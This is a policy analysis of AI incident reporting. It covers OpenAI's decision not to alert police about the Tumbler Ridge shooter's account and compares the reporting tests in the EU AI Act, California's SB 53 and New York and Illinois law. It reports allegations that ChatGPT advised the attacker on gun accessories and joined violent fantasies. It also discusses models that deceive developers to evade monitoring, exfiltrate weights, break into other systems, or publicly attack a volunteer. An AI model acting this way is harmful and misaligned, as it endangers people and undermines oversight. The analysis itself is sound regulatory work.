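In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had been describing scenarios of gun violence. According to Mother Jones (2026), staff debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided that the case did not meet the threshold of "credible and imminent" risk. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

The user was Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she shot dead her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher's aide at the local secondary school, and then herself, according to The Canadian Press (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal revealed the earlier debate.

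Canadian ministers met OpenAI's representatives in Ottawa on 24 February. The Logic reported that the federal government reconvened an expert panel on online harms and threatened legislation unless the company changed its practices. Two days after the meeting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary (2026) conceded that the company would have referred Van Rootselaar's account to the police under its newer criteria. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account, which OpenAI found only after Van Rootselaar's name became public. OpenAI promised a direct contact point for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

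O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. The date matters because, if the looser criteria were in place before 10 February, OpenAI could have used them to recheck accounts it had already banned. Solomon later said the company would recheck old cases and pass any that qualified to the RCMP. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that a spokesperson did not specifically confirm this.

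In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police (Futurism, *Too Little, Too Late*). Days later, victims' families sued OpenAI, claiming it was negligent in not reporting an account it had flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*). Survivors filed 30 more lawsuits in September, according to a news report on the website of their law firm, Edelson. The province sued in California the same month, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

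British Columbia's privacy commissioner is instead investigating how ChatGPT used personal information in its answers and whether those answers could influence behaviour. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that OpenAI has gone to court to contest an order to hand over documents.

The province's claim is plausible but hard to test. A call in June 2025 would have come eight months before the attack, and Canadian police can seek a warrant to seize guns from someone who poses a danger. Whether they would have obtained one depends partly on what the messages contained. The referral decision may not have been the only failure. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) relays allegations, published by Mother Jones in November, that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on assembling and using 3D-printed gun accessories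 and took part in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. If the allegations are true, the model should have refused long before anyone had to consider calling the police.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not break the total down by country, type of threat or outcome. The total therefore can't show how much the looser criteria changed OpenAI's behaviour.

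### When the law allows a report, and when it requires one

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally stops companies that carry or store people's messages from giving the contents to the authorities without a warrant. A company may do so if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Courts have not settled how far the Act covers chatbots, but OpenAI (2026) uses a similar test in its policy on government requests for data.

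The exception allows a company to make a report but does not require it to. In 2002 Congress removed the word "immediate" from the description of the danger, which gives a company some room to report a threat with no specified date. OpenAI's 2025 threshold was therefore partly its own choice. The exception also covers only disclosures to US authorities, which may explain why OpenAI reported a Brazilian case, described by Rijo, to the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The case involved a farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers.

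Canada's federal privacy law for businesses lets a company disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. The company must then promptly notify the person whose information it disclosed, in writing. In the EU, data protection law allows disclosure to protect someone's vital interests. The Digital Services Act also requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. This duty may not cover private chatbot conversations, because it is unclear whether they count as hosting.

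Police can also approach the company first, but this helps only when they already suspect somebody. Under OpenAI's policy, officers who make an emergency request must explain the danger and why they have no time to get a warrant or other legal order. OpenAI received ten such requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It received 28 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

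US law requires an online service that learns of child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearinghouse that passes reports to the police. Services don't have to search for the material. Since 2024, the largest services have faced fines of up to $850,000 for a first wilful failure to report and up to $1 million for later ones.

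### What happens when silence is punished

OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. Its referrals over possible violence averaged about two a day in the third quarter. Software can match an uploaded image against known abuse material, and the law requires the company to report what it finds, while a violent conversation needs interpretation and the company can decide not to report it. The figures therefore can't be used to compare how likely ChatGPT's users are to abuse children with how likely they are to plan an attack.

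NCMEC received 36.2 million reports from all sources in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. The number fell partly because a change let companies bundle duplicate reports about the same viral image. In 2024, Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford found that US police were overwhelmed and often couldn't tell which reports to investigate first. Companies left out useful details, and a report that led to a child's rescue could look much like one that led nowhere. The researchers cited an estimate that 5 to 8 per cent of reports lead to an arrest.

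Irish police received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. They confirmed abuse material in 852 and considered 409 actionable. Another 471 contained no abuse material, and these included pictures of children playing on a beach.

A low arrest rate doesn't mean the system has failed, since one report can lead police to a child who is being abused now. But police have to open the other reports to find that one. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes a November 2026 package of child-safety measures that includes support for investigators as well as a new detection tool.

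Banks have a similar duty to report transactions that look like money laundering or other crime. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year. In a 2018 survey of large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry lobby group that wants lighter rules, a median of 4 per cent of reports led to follow-up from law enforcement. That figure understates how often the reports are used, because investigators can search them without contacting the bank.

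The economist Előd Takáts explained in 2011 why penalties can make such reports less useful. A bank risks a large fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal, but an unnecessary report costs it little. It therefore reports weaker and weaker suspicions, until the authorities can no longer pick out the cases that worried the bank most. If a report costs *c* and the fine for failing to report a crime is *F*, a bank that wants only to save money will report whenever the chance of a crime exceeds *c*/*F*. With a $200 report and a $1 million fine, that threshold is one in 5,000.

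The same fine would push an AI company towards the same threshold, and its reports would be about people. If each reported user had a one in 5,000 chance of being dangerous, the police would visit 4,999 harmless users for every dangerous one. The company would bear none of the burden of those visits. Its reviewers would also have less evidence than a bank or a child-safety team, because a bank has records of real payments and an abuse image is itself evidence of a crime.

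### The case for a duty to warn, and the case against

Supporters of a duty to warn can point to *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case. A student had told a university therapist that he planned to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he later did. The state's supreme court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. An AI company may likewise be the only party that knows of a threat. It is already reading the conversation, and calling the police takes almost no effort and may save lives. Police can combine a worrying message with records the company lacks, such as earlier complaints or a gun licence. A voluntary rule also leaves the decision to a business that may lose customers if it becomes known for reporting them.

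Opponents can point to the same case, because the therapist did call the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go, and nobody warned Tarasoff. Griffin Edwards compared US states in 2014 and estimated that laws imposing a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5 per cent. Patients may hide violent thoughts from a therapist who has to report them, or therapists may avoid dangerous patients. Chatbot users could likewise keep quiet or move to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. The company would then lose the chance to calm them down or warn anyone.

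Mistakes can also do lasting damage. In 2022 the New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture, and the company reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. The Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies, which could show whether the model had encouraged him. A malicious person could also type a threat into someone else's account to get armed officers sent to the owner's home.

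These objections are stronger against a duty that punishes every missed attacker than against a duty to review serious cases properly. A law could require a company that bans someone over violence to have a qualified person consider a referral within a fixed time, record the reasons, and send the police the whole exchange if it does report. The law could penalise careless reviews and protect honest decisions, whether or not the company reports. This would not have guaranteed a call about Van Rootselaar, since OpenAI's staff did consider one, but someone would have had to justify the decision in writing, and a regulator could have examined that record.

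Nobody can yet say where the threshold for a referral should be, because companies publish so little about what happens after one. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referral counts by country. The most useful figures would be how many referrals led the police to a real danger, how many led them to someone harmless, and how many people committed violence after a company decided not to report them.

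## Deciding whether an event must be reported

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to call the police about a user, but the law's definition of a reportable event determines whether they must tell a regulator about a stolen model or an AI agent that is out of control. Sidhu and colleagues found that none of the laws they examined gives a general definition of "AI incident". Each law describes a narrower class of events, and a company has to compare what happened with that description, often before it knows all the facts.

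### The European tests

The EU AI Act's term for a reportable event is a "serious incident". Article 3(49) defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four harms:

- Death, or "serious harm to a person's health". The Act sets no measure of seriousness.
- "A serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid. Both adjectives matter, because a six-hour blackout is serious but arguably reversible.
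- An "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", for example if recruitment software discriminates against women.
- "Serious harm to property or the environment", again without a figure.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report these harms. A provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. If somebody has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. Makers of AI medical devices have to report only infringements of fundamental rights under this article, because medical device law has its own reporting rules. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the article will probably have little effect until those duties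 apply.

The Act has a separate reporting duty for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must report more than the four harms. The Code adds any "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes theft of model weights and a model copying out its own weights. It also counts mental as well as physical harm to health. A signatory whose model was stolen would therefore have to report the theft even if nobody had yet used the model to hurt anyone. A company that has not signed could argue that the Act does not require such a report.

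### California's four limbs

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident". The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines this through four alternatives, which lawyers call limbs:

1. Someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights without permission, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
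3. "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
4. The model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The second and fourth limbs depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a risk, both foreseeable and material, that one of the developer's frontier models will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people", or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

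- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a person did it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

This definition leaves out some very harmful events. If a chatbot recommended the wrong dose of a medicine and 60 patients died, the developer would not have to report it under SB 53, because bad medical advice is not on the list. Many cyberattacks would also fall outside the definition because a person directs them. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, for example, people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

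The fourth limb is the only one that clearly applies before anyone is harmed, but it does not require a developer to report a model's deception in a test built to provoke it. Deception during a test of something else, such as programming skill, may have to be reported, but only if the developer judges that it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 does not say how to measure that, and it does not define "loss of control".

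Summaries of SB 53 sometimes misstate these tests. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that companies generally have to report unauthorised access or loss of control that leads to "injuries or damages", but property damage alone does not satisfy the first or third limb. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) also includes property damage in the first limb. Its wording resembles a second definition in SB 53, which helps to determine which employees have whistleblower protection. An analysis by the California State Assembly's privacy committee describes catastrophic risks as those causing "more than 50 deaths" or $1 billion in damage. This omits serious injuries, so a reader might think that a nerve gas attack that badly injured 60 people but killed nobody could not qualify. The analysis also counts the reporting deadline from the incident, while the statute counts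 it from when the developer discovers the incident.

New York and Illinois have largely copied California. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the final version of New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. An amendment published by the New York State Senate replaced the original article, which had set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The original had also covered events such as theft of model weights if they gave evidence of an increased risk of such harm. New York therefore lowered the casualty threshold but removed a trigger that did not require casualties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the state also adopted California's revenue test for large developers, which is $500 million a year. The text of SB 315 that the Illinois General Assembly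 published before the final law has the same 50-person and $1 billion thresholds as California's law, and also uses the phrase "single incident".

New York and Illinois require less certainty than California before a developer must report. In California, the duty to report begins when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. New York requires a report whenever a developer reasonably believes that one has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes a similar test in SB 315, under which the duty begins once the developer knows enough to support a reasonable belief. Suppose a developer learns that its weights have been stolen, and a week later an attack on a hospital injures patients and appears to involve the stolen model. New York and Illinois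 would probably require a report at that point. In California, the developer could argue that it had discovered a theft and an attack, but not yet a connection between them.

### Five questions to ask in order

A company can compare the tests by asking the same five questions about each. If the law does not cover the company, it can stop at the first question. If nobody has been harmed, it still has to ask the fourth, because some triggers do not require harm.

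| Question | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule cover the company? | Yes, if it provides a high-risk AI system | Yes, if it has signed and its model poses systemic risk | Yes, if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Was AI a cause? | A causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one; for a death, suspicion is enough | A causal link or a reasonable suspicion of one | The theft or loss of control must cause the injury; for a catastrophe, the model must contribute materially |
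| What harm occurred? | Any of the four harms in Article 3(49) | The same four, with mental health included | Any death or bodily injury after theft of weights or loss of control; otherwise more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Does any trigger apply without harm? | Only, perhaps, an infringement of fundamental rights | A serious cybersecurity breach | Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
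| Do linked events count together? | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Catastrophic harm must come from a single incident |

The retailer with the refund assistant, described earlier, can stop at the first question under all three sets of AI rules because it rents its model and refund decisions are not a high-risk use. If the assistant leaks customers' addresses, the retailer may have to report the leak under data protection law, but not under these AI rules.

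The EU classifies AI safety systems for gas networks as high-risk. If such a system fails and one worker dies, the company that supplied it will have to report the death under Article 73 once that article takes effect. California's SB 53 would require a report only if the system ran on a frontier model and the failure amounted to a loss of control.

If someone steals a frontier model's weights, SB 53 does not require a report when the developer knows of no injury. The Code still requires signatories to report the theft as a serious cybersecurity breach.

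Linked events are the hardest to classify. Suppose that agents running without supervision trick 300,000 people out of $5,000 each, for a total of $1.5 billion. Theft by false pretences is on California's list, and the total is above the $1 billion threshold. The developer has to report the scheme if it counts as one incident, but if each fraud is a separate incident, none comes close to the threshold. SB 53 does not settle which reading applies. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, asking when a single incident begins and ends and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times.

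SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalty for failing to report, up to $1 million, applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### A stress test with ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues examined whether criteria like these catch the events they are meant to catch. They wrote their own framework, drawing on AI laws and on rules from fields such as finance and public health, and applied it to ten incidents. The framework is for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, not whether a company must report it to its own government. The possible outcomes are "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or offer support) and "discard".

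An assessor works through eight criteria, first checking whether AI was a causal factor and whether an exclusion applies, such as one for military systems. The assessor then escalates the event immediately, even without confirmed harm, if it involves help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, or loss of the developer's control. For other events, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause and, if there are any, judges them all together. The remaining criteria are the type and severity of harm on a five-level scale, whether containing the incident requires other countries' help, whether permanent damage in one country affects others, and whether a near miss exposed a weakness that other systems share.

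| Incident | Outcome | What decided it, or made it hard |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored espionage with Claude Code | Escalate | Met the conditions for immediate escalation |
| Sexualised images of real people made with the chatbot Grok | Escalate | Severe only when the images were judged together |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, an online platform for AI agents | Alert | Little known harm, but a serious near miss |
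| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Severe only when many conversations were judged together |
| Coding agent that publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its work | Alert | Nobody had identified the operator or the model |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin in India | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
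| OpenAI's decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge user | Discard | AI could have revealed the danger but was not treated as a cause |
| Fake news campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Linked incidents, cross-border spread and irreversible harm |
| Pro-Russian websites built to feed false claims into AI training data | Escalate | Linked incidents, cross-border spread and irreversible harm |

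The framework worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI had an identifiable role. Its result can depend heavily on what the assessor knows at the time, as in the Tumbler Ridge case. Gomez and colleagues treated ChatGPT only as a place where someone might have noticed the danger. If the allegations published in November are true and ChatGPT advised the attacker on gun accessories, it may also have been a cause, and the case would pass the first criterion.

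Two of the five escalations, the cases of accumulated harm, are less secure than the table suggests because they rest partly on the assessors' judgement. The framework's severity test requires level 4 or 5. Gomez and colleagues report that both cases passed once they had grouped the events, but that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Each reached level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no rule for adding categories together.

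The study is useful mainly for finding weak points. Gomez and colleagues chose the ten cases, wrote the framework and did the assessments themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. They identify four faults in the AI Act and SB 53 from reading the laws as they stood in April 2026, and use the test cases as illustrations. They did not test all ten cases against each law to count how many it would miss.

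The laws usually require a report only after harm is confirmed. A developer may see a thief copy its weights or its model explain how to make a weapon, but the injury will happen somewhere the developer can't observe. If it waits to confirm an injury, it may never report. Gomez and colleagues would require an earlier report when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the result.

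They also object that the laws judge each event alone. At the peak of the Grok case, users were making about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. An assessor who looked at the images one by one might see each as a matter for its victim and the police, and would miss the fault in the product that thousands an hour point to.

Some legal terms are hard to apply in practice. To detect an infringement of fundamental rights, a developer has to list the relevant obligations, work out what would infringe each one, and find signs of infringement in its own data. California's numerical thresholds are easier to apply, but they exclude a wide range of harms that fall below them. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a data breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users, which would be well below the threshold for a catastrophe.

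The last fault concerns harms that have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. (Gomez and colleagues include suicidal thinking in this figure, but OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning was separate and about twice as high.) These signs don't prove that ChatGPT caused the illness, and it has so many users that many of them will already have been unwell. Even if ChatGPT makes some of them worse, no "incident" occurs on a particular day. A law that requires companies to report events would therefore have OpenAI report either nothing or something every day.

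### Rules borrowed from disease control and banking

Other fields have dealt with several of these problems. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, governments have to notify the WHO as soon as they find a single case of certain diseases, including smallpox, SARS and any new type of influenza in humans. This duty doesn't depend on whether the patient dies or the disease spreads, because waiting to find out could make an outbreak impossible to contain.

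For diseases not on the list, the regulations have a government ask whether the event has a serious impact on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these four questions is yes, the government notifies the WHO. This allows early notice of an unfamiliar disease while keeping most routine outbreaks out of the system.

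The immediate escalation rule in Gomez and colleagues' framework is modelled on the list of notifiable diseases. Theft of model weights suits such a list because it is rare and a developer can often confirm it from network records. Help with weapons suits it less well because, unlike with smallpox, no test can distinguish a chemistry student's question from the first step of an attack. A popular chatbot also receives a great many such questions. A workable rule would need to be narrower, for example covering only answers that gave detailed, usable instructions that the developer's safeguards should have blocked.

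Banks and other financial firms in the EU follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers failures of their computer systems. According to Gomez and colleagues, its thresholds include:

- more than 10 per cent of users, or more than 100,000 clients, affected
- a duration of more than 24 hours
- an effect in two or more member states
- a financial impact above €100,000.

In general, a firm must report an incident that affects a critical service and crosses at least two thresholds. Malicious access to its systems can require a report even if the incident does not cross those thresholds. A firm can check most of the thresholds against its own records within hours, which it could not do with a criterion such as "serious harm".

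DORA also requires a firm to report incidents as one if they have the same apparent root cause, happen at least twice in six months and together meet the test for a major incident. A similar rule for AI would help when one flaw in a model leaks a few hundred records at each of 50 businesses, because the flaw would matter to a regulator even if no single leak mattered much. However, a developer has a much poorer view of its customers' products than a bank has of its own systems. The developer could group the leaks only if the businesses told it about them, and many would not know that others had the same problem.

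DORA's figures would also need to change for chatbots. A threshold of 100,000 affected people is high for a regional bank but very low for a service with hundreds of millions of users, where brief faults could exceed it several times a week. DORA avoids some of these reports by requiring incidents to meet a second threshold as well. An AI rule could similarly combine the number of people affected with the kind of harm, so that companies would have to report a leak of 100,000 medical conversations but not 100,000 slow answers.

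Gomez and colleagues propose treating harms with no clear beginning the way banks treat fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and acts when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI developers would first have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI has counted signs of psychosis and mania, while Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might distort people's beliefs or decisions. The two measures overlap but can't be added or compared. Developers would then have to measure continuously, instead of publishing occasional studies, and report when a rate jumped, rose steadily or crossed a fixed limit.

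The fixed limit is important because, if only a change triggered a report, a harmful product could stay at the same high rate indefinitely without being reported. The rule would also have to specify whether the limit applies to the rate or to the number of people affected. If a service grew by half and the rate stayed at 0.07 per cent, the number of affected users would also grow by half, and a rule based only on the rate would not account for the increase. Someone other than the developer should set the starting level, since a company that chose its own could pick a bad month and then appear to improve.

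### Where to set the threshold

A high threshold produces few reports, so an agency can read each one carefully. But authorities then learn about most failures only after serious harm, or when a company chooses to disclose them. In 2026, for example, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan attributed much of what the public knows about recent loss-of-control incidents to voluntary reports by AI companies (*ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). Her office says it is unclear whether even the intrusion into Hugging Face met SB 53's reporting threshold, though Politico reported that it did not, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

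A low reporting threshold gives earlier warning but takes up developers' time, which burdens small companies more than large ones. It also creates a collection of sensitive reports that an attacker would want to read. If there are too many reports, the agency may overlook the important ones, as police did with reports of child abuse images.

That danger is smaller here than it was for reports about users. Only a few companies train frontier models, and these events are far rarer than alarming conversations. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that companies disclosed dozens of loss-of-control incidents in recent months. If ten developers each reported 50 events a year, the agency would receive about two every working day, far fewer than the child-safety reports that OpenAI alone sends. A mistaken report would also take a company some hours of work and perhaps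 embarrass it, whereas a mistaken report about a user can send armed police to an innocent person's home.

The arguments therefore best support a low reporting threshold for a short list of events and a higher one for everything else. The list would include theft of model weights, a model breaking into someone else's system, and a model deceiving its developer in real use. If reporting these events had to wait until someone was hurt, an authority would lose time to warn other developers or possible victims. For harm from ordinary use, such as bad advice or offensive images, a numerical threshold would exclude single complaints but still capture accumulated harm. Near misses could go into a periodic summary. Because no list can cover every new kind of failure, it would also need a general question, like the WHO's, about whether the event is unusual.

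Lowering the reporting threshold would achieve little if companies did not look for incidents. California's duty to report begins when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly will discover and report fewer incidents than a careful one. OpenAI's August 2026 proposal on SB 53 would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

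In its proposal, OpenAI described the incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Because of the word "could", conduct can qualify even if it harmed nobody. But it must meet both conditions, so a model that broke into a hospital's network and shut it down without touching confidential records might not count. The quoted request also doesn't expressly ask for a lower reporting threshold, so a company could monitor its models as OpenAI proposes, find an intrusion, and still have no duty to report it because nobody was hurt.

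Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, which she introduced on 7 December 2026, would change the reporting duty. The legislature can take it up in January. Lost Coast Outpost reports that the bill would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. According to Bauer-Kahan's summary, it would also extend reporting to the kinds of loss-of-control incident seen in the summer, with much shorter deadlines. It would also cover more developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, notes that the bill cuts the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the present figure and the same as the EU's. It would also add AI systems that improve themselves to the list of catastrophic risks.

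The wider definition of an incident would probably add more reports than the lower casualty figure, although the casualty figure has attracted the most attention. SB 53 already requires a report of any death or bodily injury that follows theft of weights or loss of control. A threshold of one would mainly add cases in which between one and 50 people died or were seriously injured when a model helped with a weapon, or carried out a cyberattack or crime without supervision. Covering an intrusion in which nobody was hurt would require the separate change to the list of incidents.

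The same figure also determines which risks SB 53 requires a large developer to assess and plan for in its safety framework. If AB 1 keeps that link, a developer would have to plan for any foreseeable and material risk of a single serious injury from a listed cause. Supporters may want this. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsors the bill, said SB 53 had left Californians "somewhat safer, but certainly not safe". However, a developer whose framework must cover every such injury could give less attention to attacks that would kill thousands. Legislators could avoid this by setting a low figure for reporting what has happened and a higher one for the disasters a company must plan to prevent.

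State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, supports amending it. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Wiener considers the law's failure to cover the OpenAI intrusion a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom's administration has also recommended stronger rules, and according to Mowshowitz the state's Department of Justice is co-sponsoring AB 1. Until the legislature acts, a frontier developer in California may not have to tell the state when its model breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone.

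## Filing the report: recipients, deadlines and contents

An event that SB 53 doesn't cover may still have to be reported under other laws, most of which are not about AI. Companies that lose customers' data, for example, have long had to report it. The new AI rules add more recipients, and the deadline for a first report now ranges from one hour in China to 15 days in California.

### Who must tell whom, and by when

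| Rule and status | Who reports, and to whom | First deadline | What starts the clock | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: formally applicable since August 2026, with little practical effect yet | Providers of high-risk systems, to a national authority or the EU's AI Office | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 for other harm | Awareness of the incident | Set by member states; €15 million or 3% of turnover for providers the AI Office supervises |
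| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice: in force | Providers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days for signatories of the Code | Awareness that the model was involved | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California's SB 53: in force | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Discovery | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
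| New York's RAISE Act: from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315: from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, to the state's emergency management agency | Probably 72 hours | Reasonable belief | Civil penalties |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act: reporting in force since 11 September 2026 | Makers of connected products, to a national cyber response team | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Awareness | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
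| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive: in force through national laws | Operators in listed sectors, to a national response team or authority | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Awareness | €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law: in force | Whoever decides how personal data is used, to a data protection authority | 72 hours | Awareness | €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| CIRCIA, a US federal law: no duty until the final rule takes effect | Operators of critical infrastructure, to CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Reasonable belief; payment | Subpoena, then court action |
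| China's incident reporting measures: in force since November 2025 | Network operators, to the regulator and in some cases the police | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others | Discovery of an incident above set thresholds | Fines under the Cybersecurity Law |

The entry for Illinois is the least certain. As in New York, the reporting period starts when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, which suggests that the deadline is also 72 hours. Developers should check the deadline in the enacted text.

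When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how many days it allows. Under the GDPR, regulators treat a company as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that personal data has been exposed, so the 72 hours do not run during a short investigation of an alarm. California's 15 days run from discovery, which, as explained earlier, is easier to dispute than New York's standard of reasonable belief. A company can defend the start date it used if it records when it learned each fact and who decided what that fact meant.

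### Whether the EU postponed Article 73

Article 73 of the AI Act still applies from 2 August 2026, although the Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment to the Act, is widely described as a delay to the rules for high-risk systems. The amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in another chapter. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules.

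Even so, probably nobody has to report under Article 73 until Article 6 applies. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, has been postponed. The amendment does not explicitly say that reporting is postponed too, so a provider of hiring software whose product caused serious harm next month would be wise to ask its national authority.

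A second change may matter for longer. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore sell a private employer a recruitment tool in November 2027, leave its design unchanged, and perhaps never have to file an Article 73 report about it.

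The amendment also changes where some reports go. Under Article 73, providers normally report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident occurred. Under the new Article 75(1a), a provider reports to the AI Office instead if it built the high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions that include critical infrastructure and AI in regulated products. The AI Office also handles high-risk systems integrated into very large online platforms. The Office passes the information it receives to the authority in the provider's home country.

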